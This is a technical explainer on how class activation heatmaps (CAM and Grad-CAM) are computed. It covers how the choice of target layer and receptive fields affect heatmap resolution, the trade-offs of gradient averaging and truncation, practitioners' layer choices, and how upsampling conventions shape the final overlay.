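# Target layer choice and spatial resolution in class activation heatmaps

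## How a class activation heatmap is made and why it is coarse

A class activation heatmap is a coloured overlay that shows which parts of an image pushed a neural network towards a chosen class, such as "tiger cat". Its main use is to check what an image classifier relies on. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses and found that its heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles. This was because 78% of the doctor pictures in the training set showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

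Class activation heatmaps are made from convolutional networks, which process an image in a sequence of layers. Each heatmap comes from the output of one layer, called the target layer. This output is a grid of numbers, which is fine in early layers (near the image) and coarse in late ones (near the class output). Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, that layer produces a heatmap of 49 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels.

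### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into one cell of an output grid, called a feature map. A colour picture enters the network as three grids (red, green and blue), each of which is called a channel. A kernel has a separate set of weights for each incoming channel and adds the results together, so each kernel produces one feature map. A layer with 64 kernels outputs 64 feature maps, which are also called channels. After the convolution, most networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

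*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) names two principles behind convolutional layers: local connectivity (each output depends on a small patch of the input) and weight sharing (the same kernel is applied at every position). Heatmaps depend on both, because together they make places in the feature map correspond to places in the picture. If a cat's ear moves to the right in the photograph, the response to the ear moves to the right in the feature map. Fully connected layers, which link every input to every output and often come at the end of a network, lose that correspondence.

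Feature maps shrink on the way through the network for two reasons. One is stride, the number of positions that the kernel moves between stops. With a stride of 2 the kernel skips every second position in each direction, which leaves about a quarter of the cells. The other is pooling, in which a layer slides a window over each feature map and keeps only a summary of what lies inside, usually the maximum. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output width for both operations:

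$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

Here $i$ is the input width, $k$ the width of the kernel or pooling window, $s$ the stride, and $p$ the padding (the number of rows of zeros that the layer adds on each side). The brackets mean rounding down.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, which makes the formula easy to follow. The network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. All its convolutions use 3 by 3 kernels with stride 1 and padding 1, so they leave the width unchanged: (224 + 2 − 3)/1 + 1 = 224. Only the five pooling layers, which have 2 by 2 windows and stride 2, shrink the grid. The first reduces the width to (224 − 2)/2 + 1 = 112, and each later one halves it again.

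*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which shrinks the grid more abruptly at the start. Its first layer has 7 by 7 kernels with stride 2, and a pooling layer with stride 2 follows, so the grid is 56 by 56 before the network's four main stages. The second, third and fourth stages each halve the grid's width and height with a stride-2 convolution.

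| Grid | Image pixels per cell | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 224 × 224 | 1 × 1 | first block, 64 channels | none |
| 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 | second block, 128 channels | first convolution, 64 channels |
| 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | third block, 256 channels | first stage, 256 channels |
| 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | fourth block, 512 channels | second stage, 512 channels |
| 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | fifth block, 512 channels | third stage, 1,024 channels |
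| 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | after the last pooling, 512 channels | fourth stage, 2,048 channels |

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 comes before the final pooling, so a heatmap from that layer has 14 by 14 cells, compared with 7 by 7 for ResNet-50.

He and colleagues double the number of kernels, and so the number of channels, whenever they halve the grid, which keeps the computing time per layer about constant. The deeper layers can therefore detect more kinds of pattern, but at fewer positions. This suits classification, which needs only one label for the whole picture, but having fewer positions makes a heatmap coarse.

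### How much of the image one cell depends on

The receptive field of a cell is the set of all image pixels that can affect it. For a network with a single path from image to output, such as VGG-16, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width $r$ after $L$ layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ the stride of layer $i$. The product of the earlier strides is just the distance, in image pixels, between two neighbouring cells of the layer's input. So each layer widens the field by its kernel width minus one, times that distance.

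In VGG-16, the first 3 by 3 convolution has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and the second adds 2 pixels, making 5. The first pooling layer has a window of width 2 and adds 1, making 6. Neighbouring cells now lie two pixels apart, so each of the next two convolutions adds 4 pixels. Before pooling, the receptive field is 14 pixels wide at the end of the second block, 40 at the end of the third, 92 at the end of the fourth and 196 at the end of the fifth. Each convolution in the fifth block adds 32 pixels, although its kernel is the same size as the one that added 2 in the first block. The final pooling layer brings the total to 212, the figure Araujo and colleagues list for the whole convolutional part of the network.

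The listed receptive field for ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Each of the 49 cells in its last grid can therefore respond to every pixel of the image. However, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels near the centre of a receptive field have much more influence than those at its edge.

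A cell needs a wide receptive field to respond to a whole head or wheel. A cell with a field of 5 pixels can register little more than an edge or a spot of colour, because nothing outside that field reaches it.

### The CAM and Grad-CAM formulas

The last convolutional layer outputs hundreds or thousands of feature maps, which a heatmap method has to combine into one. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the oldest such method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM applies to networks that end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, followed by a single layer of weights that turns those means into class scores.

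Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant term, the score of class $c$ is

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The second form only changes the order of addition. The bracket contains one number per cell, and those numbers are the CAM heatmap:

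$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The class score is exactly the average of the heatmap's cells, so each cell contributes to the score in proportion to its value. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, without the $1/Z$, which changes only the scale of the map.)

The drawback of CAM is that it requires a network with a special ending. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new ending and trained the network further. Its top prediction was then wrong on 33.4% of validation images, up from 31.2%. The map also described the altered network rather than the original.

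Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gets its weights from the unaltered network instead. It uses the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which measures how much the score of class $c$ would change for a small change in one cell of one feature map. The score here is the raw one, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Averaging the gradient over all the cells of a feature map gives one weight per channel:

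$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative results set to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture. Without the ReLU, maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

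On a network that already has the ending CAM requires, Grad-CAM returns the CAM map divided by a constant, apart from the ReLU. This is because the gradient of the score is $w^c_k / Z$ at every cell of feature map $k$, so its average is also $w^c_k / Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the constant disappears when the map is scaled for display. ResNet-50 has this ending, so at its last layer Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM with the negative cells set to zero.

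Everywhere else the formula is an approximation, and the cells of the heatmap don't have to average to the score. There may be several nonlinear layers between the target layer and the score, and the gradient describes their behaviour only for small changes around the present image. Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer as its target, but with an earlier layer, a single weight per channel has to summarize more of the network.

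To illustrate all the steps, suppose the target layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, with the invented values and gradients below.

| Cell | Channel 1 value | Channel 1 gradient | Channel 2 value | Channel 2 gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| top right | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bottom left | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |
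| bottom right | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradients of channel 1 add up to 2, so its weight is 2/4 = 0.5. Those of channel 2 add up to −1, so its weight is −0.25. The top right cell gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The bottom left cell, where only channel 2 is active, gets −1, which the ReLU sets to 0.

The averaging throws something away. In channel 1 the gradient at the top left is four times the gradient at the bottom left, yet both cells get the weight 0.5. (LayerCAM, a later method, keeps a separate weight for each cell.)

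### From the grid to the overlay

The map needs two more steps before it can be laid over the photograph. Upsampling enlarges the grid to the size of the image by filling in values between the cells. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) notes that CAM and Grad-CAM both use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. Normalization then subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and can be shown on a colour scale. In the example, the smallest value is 0 and the largest is 2, so normalizing the four cells before enlargement gives 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.5.

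Normalization sets the brightest spot in a heatmap to 1 as long as the values in the map differ, whether the class score was high or close to zero. Two heatmaps side by side can therefore show where the evidence for each class lies, but not which class had more of it.

Upsampling produces a smooth picture with 50,176 values, but for ResNet-50 they all derive from 49. Since 224/7 = 32, each of the 49 cells stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a bird's eye and beak fall within the same block, they share one number before upsampling, so the enlarged map cannot show which one mattered. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each block is 16 by 16 pixels, which is still larger than many of the details that separate one species from another.

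A cell only roughly stands for its 32 by 32 pixel block. The 32 pixels are the spacing between neighbouring cells, and the block is where the overlay puts a cell's value. With the strides and paddings that Araujo and colleagues list, the receptive fields of the cells in VGG-16's 7 by 7 grid are centred exactly on their blocks. In the version of ResNet-50 that they measured, the receptive fields are centred 13.5 pixels above and to the left of the middle of their blocks.

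An earlier target layer gives a finer heatmap, but a noisier one with a much weaker tie to the class. The first stage of ResNet-50 has a grid of 56 by 56, so a heatmap from there has 3,136 cells, each for a block of 4 by 4 pixels. But the cells of an early layer have small receptive fields and respond to edges and textures, which appear in pictures of nearly everything, so it's much less clear how a weighted sum of them relates to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layers to offer "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information". In a later version of the paper, they added that Grad-CAM maps get progressively worse at earlier layers, which they attributed to the smaller receptive fields.

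## Grad-CAM computed at early and late layers of the same network

The claim that Grad-CAM gets worse at earlier layers started from pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues computed the heatmap for "tiger cat" at different convolutional layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, and compared the results by eye. The closer the target layer was to the image, the worse the heatmap located the cat. They measured localization error for several other design choices, but not for depth. (Later work did measure it, on grids made of several photographs.)

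In ResNet-200, a 200-layer relative of ResNet-50, the decline came in steps. Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer and from other blocks in the last stage located both the cat and the dog in the picture. In earlier stages, which have finer grids, Grad-CAM failed to find the right animal. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed a similar trend. In another ResNet-200, part of a system that answers questions about pictures, the heatmap changed little between most neighbouring layers and more across layers that reduce the dimensions of the feature maps.

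On a ResNet, it matters a lot which stage the target layer is in, and much less which layer within the stage. Even a slightly finer map requires a target layer from an earlier stage.

The pictures don't show why the maps get worse at earlier stages, because several things change at once. Earlier stages have smaller receptive fields, fewer channels, and more layers between the target layer and the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the decline to the receptive fields, but it could also come partly from the way Grad-CAM computes its weights. The distinction matters because a user can change how the weights are computed without modifying the network, but can't enlarge an early layer's receptive fields without doing so.

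### What early and late channels respond to

A channel in the first block of VGG-16 may respond to edges between dark and light, whether they are on the cat's whiskers, the dog's collar or the window frame behind them. Grad-CAM multiplies the channel's whole feature map by one number, so no weight can make that channel highlight only the cat. Combining all 64 channels helps only a little. The sum can favour orange edges over blue ones, for example, but it will then highlight every orange edge in the picture.

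Selvaraju and colleagues give some evidence of what channels in the last convolutional layer respond to. They named the channels using a method by Bau and colleagues, which compares the places where a channel is active with objects and materials that people have outlined in pictures. They then looked at the channels with the five highest and five lowest Grad-CAM weights for a class. In a VGG-16 trained to recognize places, channels with high weights for "book-store" had names such as "book" and "shelf", while those with strongly negative weights had names such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car", which don't occur in pictures of bookshops.

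The channel names are approximate. To be named after an object, a channel's active region had to overlap the outlined object by only 5% of their combined area, and even this low threshold excluded some channels that should have been named. In one picture, the heatmap correctly fell on a door, but the channels that detect doors hadn't passed the threshold.

Still, the example shows why a single weight per channel can work at a late layer. If a channel responds to shelves, a shelf anywhere in the picture is evidence for a bookshop, so one positive weight suits the channel. It's hard to say what weight an early-layer channel for vertical edges should have, because vertical edges are evidence for a bookshop when they belong to book spines but for something else when they belong to tree trunks.

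### One weight for a whole feature map

At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the gradient is the same at every cell of a feature map, so averaging it loses nothing. At earlier layers the gradient varies between cells, and averaging loses that variation. The effect of a slightly stronger response at one early cell depends on how later layers combine it with the responses around it. For example, a stronger response to stripes may raise the "tiger cat" score if the stripes are on the cat's back, but on a fence it may strengthen the evidence for another class and lower the "tiger cat" score.

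Max pooling makes the gradient even patchier. A pooling layer with 2 by 2 windows passes on only the largest of four values, so a small change in any of the other three has no effect. If the target layer comes directly before such a layer, as the last convolution in each block of VGG-16 does, the gradient is zero for at least three quarters of the cells in every feature map.

In an invented example, one early channel responds to stripes, and its gradients at four cells add up to 0.2. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, giving the channel a weight of 0.2/4 = 0.05. The channel's contribution to the heatmap at each cell is 0.05 times its activation there.

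| Cell | Value | Gradient | Contribution to the Grad-CAM map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat's back | 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| fence | 4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| cat's tail | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| sky | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The fence appears as bright as the cat's back, although a stronger response at the fence would lower the score. If the gradient at the fence were −0.6 instead, the average would be zero and the channel would contribute nothing to the heatmap, even though the score depends on it at all four cells. Averaging can therefore spread a channel's weight to places where the channel lowers the class score, or cancel a channel that affects the score.

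Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, write that earlier work on heatmaps had tried to reduce "shattered gradients" in early feature maps, meaning gradients that vary almost like noise. They don't count how often the gradient changes sign across an early feature map, but their experiments offer indirect evidence that averaging gradients does harm, because they apply both Grad-CAM and LayerCAM, which gives each cell its own weight, to the same network.

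### Class information in the early stages of VGG-16

Dong and colleagues disagreed with the view that early layers are useless for Grad-CAM. They computed heatmaps at the end of each of VGG-16's five blocks, which they call stages. The early heatmaps showed high-resolution detail of the objects, mixed with a lot of noise from the rest of the picture.

To measure this, they used the heatmaps for segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object. They trained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, using only image labels, not object outlines. They turned each heatmap into a region with Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best splits the pixels into two groups, and compared the regions with hand-drawn outlines. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area the two regions share divided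 by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes and given as a percentage.

The table sets their scores for plain Grad-CAM beside the receptive field at the end of each block, before pooling.

| Stage of VGG-16 | Receptive field (pixels) | mIoU of the Grad-CAM map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 10.13 |
| 2 | 14 | 10.87 |
| 3 | 40 | 11.68 |
| 4 | 92 | 14.03 |
| 5 | 196 | 25.31 |

These scores support Selvaraju and colleagues much more than they support the idea that early maps are useful. Stage 5 scores far higher than the others, and the first three stages score nearly the same. Dong and colleagues give no score for an uninformative map, so it's unclear whether the early maps do better than chance.

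There are two reasons to be cautious about interpreting the low scores. First, a map gets a higher mIoU when it fills the whole object, so a fine map that marked only a cat's outline and stripes would score badly even if every marked pixel lay on the cat. Second, the scores don't follow receptive field size very closely. A 92-pixel field is wide enough to take in many heads and wheels, yet stage 4 scores only about 4 points more than stage 1, so something besides small receptive fields is probably keeping its score low.

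Their remedy is gradient truncation, which discards small and negative gradients before the averaging. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. The new weight is

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} \, \mathbb{1}\left[ g^k_{ij} \geq t_k \right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. The threshold $t_k$ is a percentile of the positive gradients in that feature map, and the user sets the percentile $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$ all positive gradients stay and all negative ones become zero. With $\delta = 20$ the smallest fifth of the positive gradients goes as well. The idea behind this is that larger gradients mark more important features and contain less noise, which Dong and colleagues assume rather than show.

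In the striped-fence example with $\delta = 0$, truncation keeps only the gradients 0.6 and 0.1. The channel's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.175 because negative gradients no longer cancel the positive ones. The fence still gets the same brightness as the cat's back, because a single weight applies to the whole feature map. Truncation changes how much each channel counts relative to the others, but it can't move a channel's contribution from one place to another.

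After truncation, Dong and colleagues enlarge the maps from all five stages to the same size and add them. They tested the combination on PASCAL VOC and on KSDD2, a set of images of industrial surfaces, some with defects.

| Method | Stages used | mIoU on PASCAL VOC | mIoU on KSDD2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 5 | 25.31 | 25.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 to 5 | 21.57 | not reported |
| Truncated Grad-CAM, δ = 0 | 5 | 26.23 | not reported |
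| Truncated Grad-CAM, δ = 0 | 1 to 5 | 26.87 | 33.01 |
| Truncated Grad-CAM, δ = 20 | 1 to 5 | 28.34 | 35.37 |
| LayerCAM | 5 | 26.14 | 20.50 |
| LayerCAM | 1 to 5 | 30.83 | 28.92 |

On PASCAL VOC, adding the early stages to plain Grad-CAM lowers the score by almost 4 points. With truncation at $\delta = 0$, adding them raises the score by only 0.64 points over stage 5 alone. The gain is larger at $\delta = 20$, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the early stages because there is no score for stage 5 alone at that setting.

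Adding stages 1 to 4 raises LayerCAM's score by 4.69 points but lowers Grad-CAM's on the same network. The early feature maps must therefore contain some usable information about where the object is, and Grad-CAM must lose a good part of it by averaging gradients into a single weight per channel. That makes averaging itself a cause of bad early maps. The scores don't rule out small receptive fields as another cause, because they are for early maps added to a late one. Dong and colleagues don't report how LayerCAM or truncated Grad-CAM does at an early stage alone.

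On the surface defects the order reverses, and truncated Grad-CAM at $\delta = 20$ beats five-stage LayerCAM by 6.45 points. This may be because a scratch or stain is itself a small patch of unusual texture, so an early channel that responds to such patches is already close to a defect detector, and one weight for the whole feature map is enough. Truncated Grad-CAM improves on plain Grad-CAM mainly by marking less clean surface. Precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to a defect, rises from 27.79% to 40.88%, while recall, the share of defect pixels that the map marks, drops from 77.63% to 72.42%.

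$\delta$ needs some tuning. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 90 on the defect pictures, in steps of 10. Scores rose and then fell as $\delta$ increased, and truncation generally helped between 0 and 40. The curves for the training and test pictures were similar, so a user with some outlined examples can probably use them to choose a good value.

Discarding negative gradients also has the drawback that evidence for another class no longer counts against the chosen one. In the earlier two-channel example, truncation would set the second channel's negative weight to zero, raising the top right cell from 0.5 to 1.

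Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier tested a more extreme version of the same idea. They discarded negative gradients at every ReLU while backpropagating from the score to the target layer, and the localization error rose from 59.65% to 83.95%. They concluded that negative gradients are important for distinguishing classes. Dong and colleagues discard negative gradients only at the target layer, so that result doesn't directly apply to their method, and their own scores went up. They acknowledge that adding up several layers may change how well the map separates classes, but their tests don't include the obvious check of comparing the maps for two classes in the same picture.

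### The same trend in a much smaller network

In *DeepMerge*, Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell merging galaxies from others in simulated Hubble Space Telescope images. The network has only three convolutional layers, with 8, 16 and 32 channels, and its test accuracy on images without added noise was 79%. For one such image, they computed Grad-CAM at all three layers, and the quality of the map improved from the first layer to the third.

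This is again a judgement by eye, on a single picture, but it's useful because the network is so unlike VGG-16 or ResNet-200. The images are 75 pixels wide, and the feature maps of the three layers are 75, 37 and 18 cells wide. The receptive-field formula gives field widths of 5, 10 and 20 pixels. The best target layer in this network has the 20-pixel field, which in VGG-16 would belong to a very early layer, somewhere between the end of the second block and the end of the third.

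So a layer isn't bad for Grad-CAM just because its receptive field is below some fixed number of pixels. Part of the explanation is surely that 20 pixels is more than a quarter of the width of these images, but only 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image. Ćiprijanović and colleagues instead argue that the target layer should be close to the output that the heatmap is supposed to explain. This fits with the problem of averaging, since the gradient has less room to vary when there are fewer layers between the target and the output. One picture isn't enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

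The tradeoff is milder in a small network. DeepMerge's last convolutional layer produces an 18 by 18 map for a small image, so each cell covers about 4 by 4 pixels. At this resolution, Ćiprijanović and colleagues could see that the important regions for mergers were larger, more complex and at the edges of the galaxies, while those for other galaxies were smaller and more compact.

### Which layer people use

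Recent users of Grad-CAM mostly choose layers near the end of the network. Three medical papers from 2025 and 2026 show typical choices, though they are not a systematic survey.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) applies Grad-CAM to the final stage of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. The system combines five trained copies of the network, but the heatmaps come from only one copy and don't affect the system's decisions.

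Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM*, computed heatmaps at the last convolutional layer of EfficientNet-B0, a small network for images of 224 by 224 pixels. They point out that a map from such a layer typically has 7 by 7 cells and can't outline single lesions. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is much larger than most pimples in a photograph of a whole face. The heatmaps concentrated on the forehead, cheeks and chin, where acne usually occurs, and the researchers treat this as a check of plausibility rather than clinical proof.

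Frees, Bolling and Bhagirath (2025), in *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification*, used slightly earlier layers. For breast ultrasound and knee scans, they averaged the Grad-CAM maps from the second-to-last and third-to-last layer groups of ResNet-50. They justify this by citing Selvaraju and colleagues as having validated late layers empirically. That validation consists of the pictures described above, in which Grad-CAM on ResNets did badly before the last stage. At least one of the two averaged groups lies before the last stage, so the citation only partly supports the choice.

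Many users rely on their software to choose the target layer. pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the documentation of an open-source library of heatmap methods, suggests a layer for each common architecture. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 it is `model.layer4[-1]`, the last block of the fourth stage. Salesforce's *Grad-CAM for image classification (PyTorch)*, a tutorial for a different library, uses the same layer for ResNet-50. For VGG and DenseNet-161, pytorch-grad-cam suggests `model.features[-1]`, the last element of the convolutional part, and its package page for release 1.5.7 adds MobileNet to that group. The suggested layer for vision transformers, which aren't convolutional networks, is also in the final block.

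The library can also average the maps from several layers, which its documentation recommends for users who are unsure which layer will work best. For earlier layers, the documentation suggests LayerCAM.

These settings are worth checking before use. Zeng and colleagues warn that many Grad-CAM programs contain a fixed layer name from one network and can fail without an error message when someone swaps in another. In the standard PyTorch version of VGG-16, the layer suggested for VGG, the last element of `features`, is the final pooling layer rather than the last convolution, and it gives a map of 7 by 7 cells. Choosing `model.features[-2]`, the ReLU right after the last convolution, gives 14 by 14 cells, four times as many, and still comes after every convolution.

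## Enlarging a coarse map to image size

Most users get a map of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, which their software enlarges to cover the photograph. The enlargement method affects the shape and extent of the bright blobs and their position near the border. The network produces none of these effects, although they look like its output in the finished overlay.

For example, suppose a 7 by 7 map has the value 1 in its middle cell and 0 in the other 48, and the image is 224 pixels wide.

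### Squares and diamonds

Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives each pixel the value of the nearest cell. The active cell becomes a bright square of 32 by 32 pixels with hard edges, and everything else stays dark.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes bilinear interpolation, which CAM and Grad-CAM use. For each pixel of the large image, the software finds the corresponding position on the small grid, takes the four nearest cells and weights them by how close they are. A pixel 8 pixels to the right of and 8 pixels above the active cell's centre is a quarter of the way to the next cell in both directions. The active cell gets the weight 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The other three cells share the remaining weight but are all 0, so the pixel's value is 0.5625.

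In general, a pixel that lies $x$ pixels across and $y$ pixels up or down from the centre of the active cell gets the value

$$B(x, y) = \left(1 - \frac{|x|}{32}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|y|}{32}\right)$$

as long as both distances are below 32, and 0 otherwise. The bright patch is now 64 pixels wide, twice the width of the cell. Its value is 0.5 at the middle of each side of the cell's block and 0.25 at the block's corners.

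Multiplying out the brackets shows what shape the patch has:

$$B(x, y) = 1 - \frac{|x| + |y|}{32} + \frac{|x||y|}{1024}$$

Near the centre, the last term is tiny. At $x = y = 4$, it adds only 0.016, while the middle term subtracts 0.25. The brightness there depends almost entirely on $|x| + |y|$. Points where that sum is constant form a diamond, so the contours near the peak are diamonds. Farther out, the last term makes the contours' sides bulge, and the outermost contour is an upright square.

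The brightness also has a crease along the horizontal and vertical lines through the centre, because it rises steadily up to each line and then immediately starts to fall. On a high-contrast colour scale, the creases can look like a cross.

The smooth patch contains no more information than the hard-edged square. As *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) points out, the weights in bilinear interpolation depend only on the relative positions of the cells and pixels. Two photographs that produce the same 49 numbers therefore get the same overlay, even if a cat's outline is crisp in one and obscured by fog in the other. A bilinear map's maximum is always at the centre of a cell, so the brightest point can be in only 49 places.

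*CAMERAS* (2021) includes a lemma that bilinear interpolation tends to be more accurate when the enlargement is smaller, which is a reason to prefer a 14 by 14 map to a 7 by 7 one. However, accuracy here means closeness to a finer original map, and the last layer of ResNet-50 computes no such map for interpolation to recover.

### Where the corner cells go

Enlarging the map also requires a convention for where to put each cell's value on the image. *What we should use align_corners = False*, a post on the PyTorch forum, illustrates the two conventions. One treats cells as small areas and lines up the outer edges of the map with those of the image, while the other treats cells as points and puts the centres of the corner cells on the corner pixels.

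With pixels and cells numbered from 0, the area convention puts cell $i$ of a 7-cell row at pixel $32i + 15.5$, and the point convention puts it at $\frac{223}{6}i$.

| Cell | Position, outer edges aligned | Position, corner centres aligned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 47.5 | 37.2 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 111.5 | 111.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 143.5 | 148.7 | 5.2 |
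| 5 | 175.5 | 185.8 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 207.5 | 223 | 15.5 |

The choice makes no difference in the middle of the picture, where most photographers put their subject. It moves a blob at the border by about half a cell, and a blob in a corner by about half a cell both horizontally and vertically.

The area convention is right for VGG-16, because the receptive fields are centred on the blocks, but it's less suitable for ResNet-50. According to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, if every kernel has an odd width $k$ and padding $(k-1)/2$, the centres of the receptive fields lie at pixel 0 and then at multiples of the total stride. The usual PyTorch version of ResNet-50 has this padding, so its centres are at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on, up to 192. The area convention therefore draws every value 15.5 pixels too far to the right and 15.5 pixels too low. The point convention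 places the top left cell correctly but draws the bottom right one 31 pixels too far to the right and 31 pixels too low.

The documentation for PyTorch's resizing function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, lists nearest-neighbour as the default method. A user who wants a smooth map has to select a smooth method, which follows the area convention unless `align_corners=True` is set. Debian's *upsampling.py*, a copy of PyTorch source code, has the same two defaults for the `Upsample` module. PyTorch's older `upsample` functions use the point convention, according to an answer in the forum thread *Bilinear upsampling vs Bilinear interpolation*. Two programs described as using bilinear upsampling can therefore draw the same corner blob 15.5 pixels apart.

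Smaller differences appear at the image's edges. With the area convention, the outermost 16 pixels lie beyond the centres of the last cells, and PyTorch's resizing function fills that strip by repeating the border values. A related function, which samples an image at arbitrary positions, uses zeros outside the image by default, according to torchsample's *About Align Corners*. With that default, a corner cell with the value 1 would fade to 0.25 at the corner of the picture.

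PyTorch also offers bicubic interpolation, which produces rounder blobs but can overshoot, giving values below the smallest cell or above the largest. If normalization comes after enlargement, subtracting a negative minimum raises all the zeros and gives the empty background a faint tint. Setting negative values to zero before normalizing avoids this.

### Spreading each cell over its receptive field

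Bilinear interpolation spreads a cell's value only as far as the centres of the neighbouring cells. Kim and colleagues argued that this is too narrow because each cell depends on a much larger part of the image. They proposed spreading each value over the pixels that influence the cell.

To do this, Kim and colleagues needed to know the cell's effective receptive field, the region of pixels that noticeably affects it. Luo and colleagues had found that this region fills only a fraction of the full receptive field and has a Gaussian shape. Kim and colleagues measured it for the last feature maps of VGG-16 by computing the gradient with respect to the image pixels and averaging it over various images. A two-dimensional Gaussian fitted the result closely ($R^2$ = 0.99), with a standard deviation of 31.8 pixels horizontally and 33.4 vertically.

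Each cell's block in VGG-16's 14 by 14 map is 16 pixels wide, half the fitted curve's standard deviation. Under that curve, less than 4% of a cell's sensitivity falls inside its own block, and the rest falls on pixels that an overlay assigns to other cells.

Kim and colleagues' Gaussian upsampling centres a copy of the fitted curve on each cell, multiplies it by the cell's value and adds up all 196 copies:

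$$L^c_{xy} = \sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij} \exp\left[-\frac{(x - 16i)^2}{2\sigma_X^2} - \frac{(y - 16j)^2}{2\sigma_Y^2}\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are pixel positions, $i$ and $j$ number the cells, and $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the two measured standard deviations. At the centre of a cell, the neighbouring cell has 88% of the weight of the cell itself, whereas with bilinear interpolation it would have none.

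The result is much blurrier than a bilinear map. Two equally bright cells merge into one blob unless they are more than two standard deviations apart, which is about 64 pixels or four cells. Kim and colleagues say they are trying to show how large an area each value refers to, not to increase resolution.

They also reported that Grad-CAM's bilinear maps often contained cross and rhombus patterns. The creases and diamond contours described above would explain these patterns. A Gaussian doesn't produce them because its contours are ellipses, which are nearly circular with these two standard deviations. A map without these artifacts can still misrepresent what the network used.

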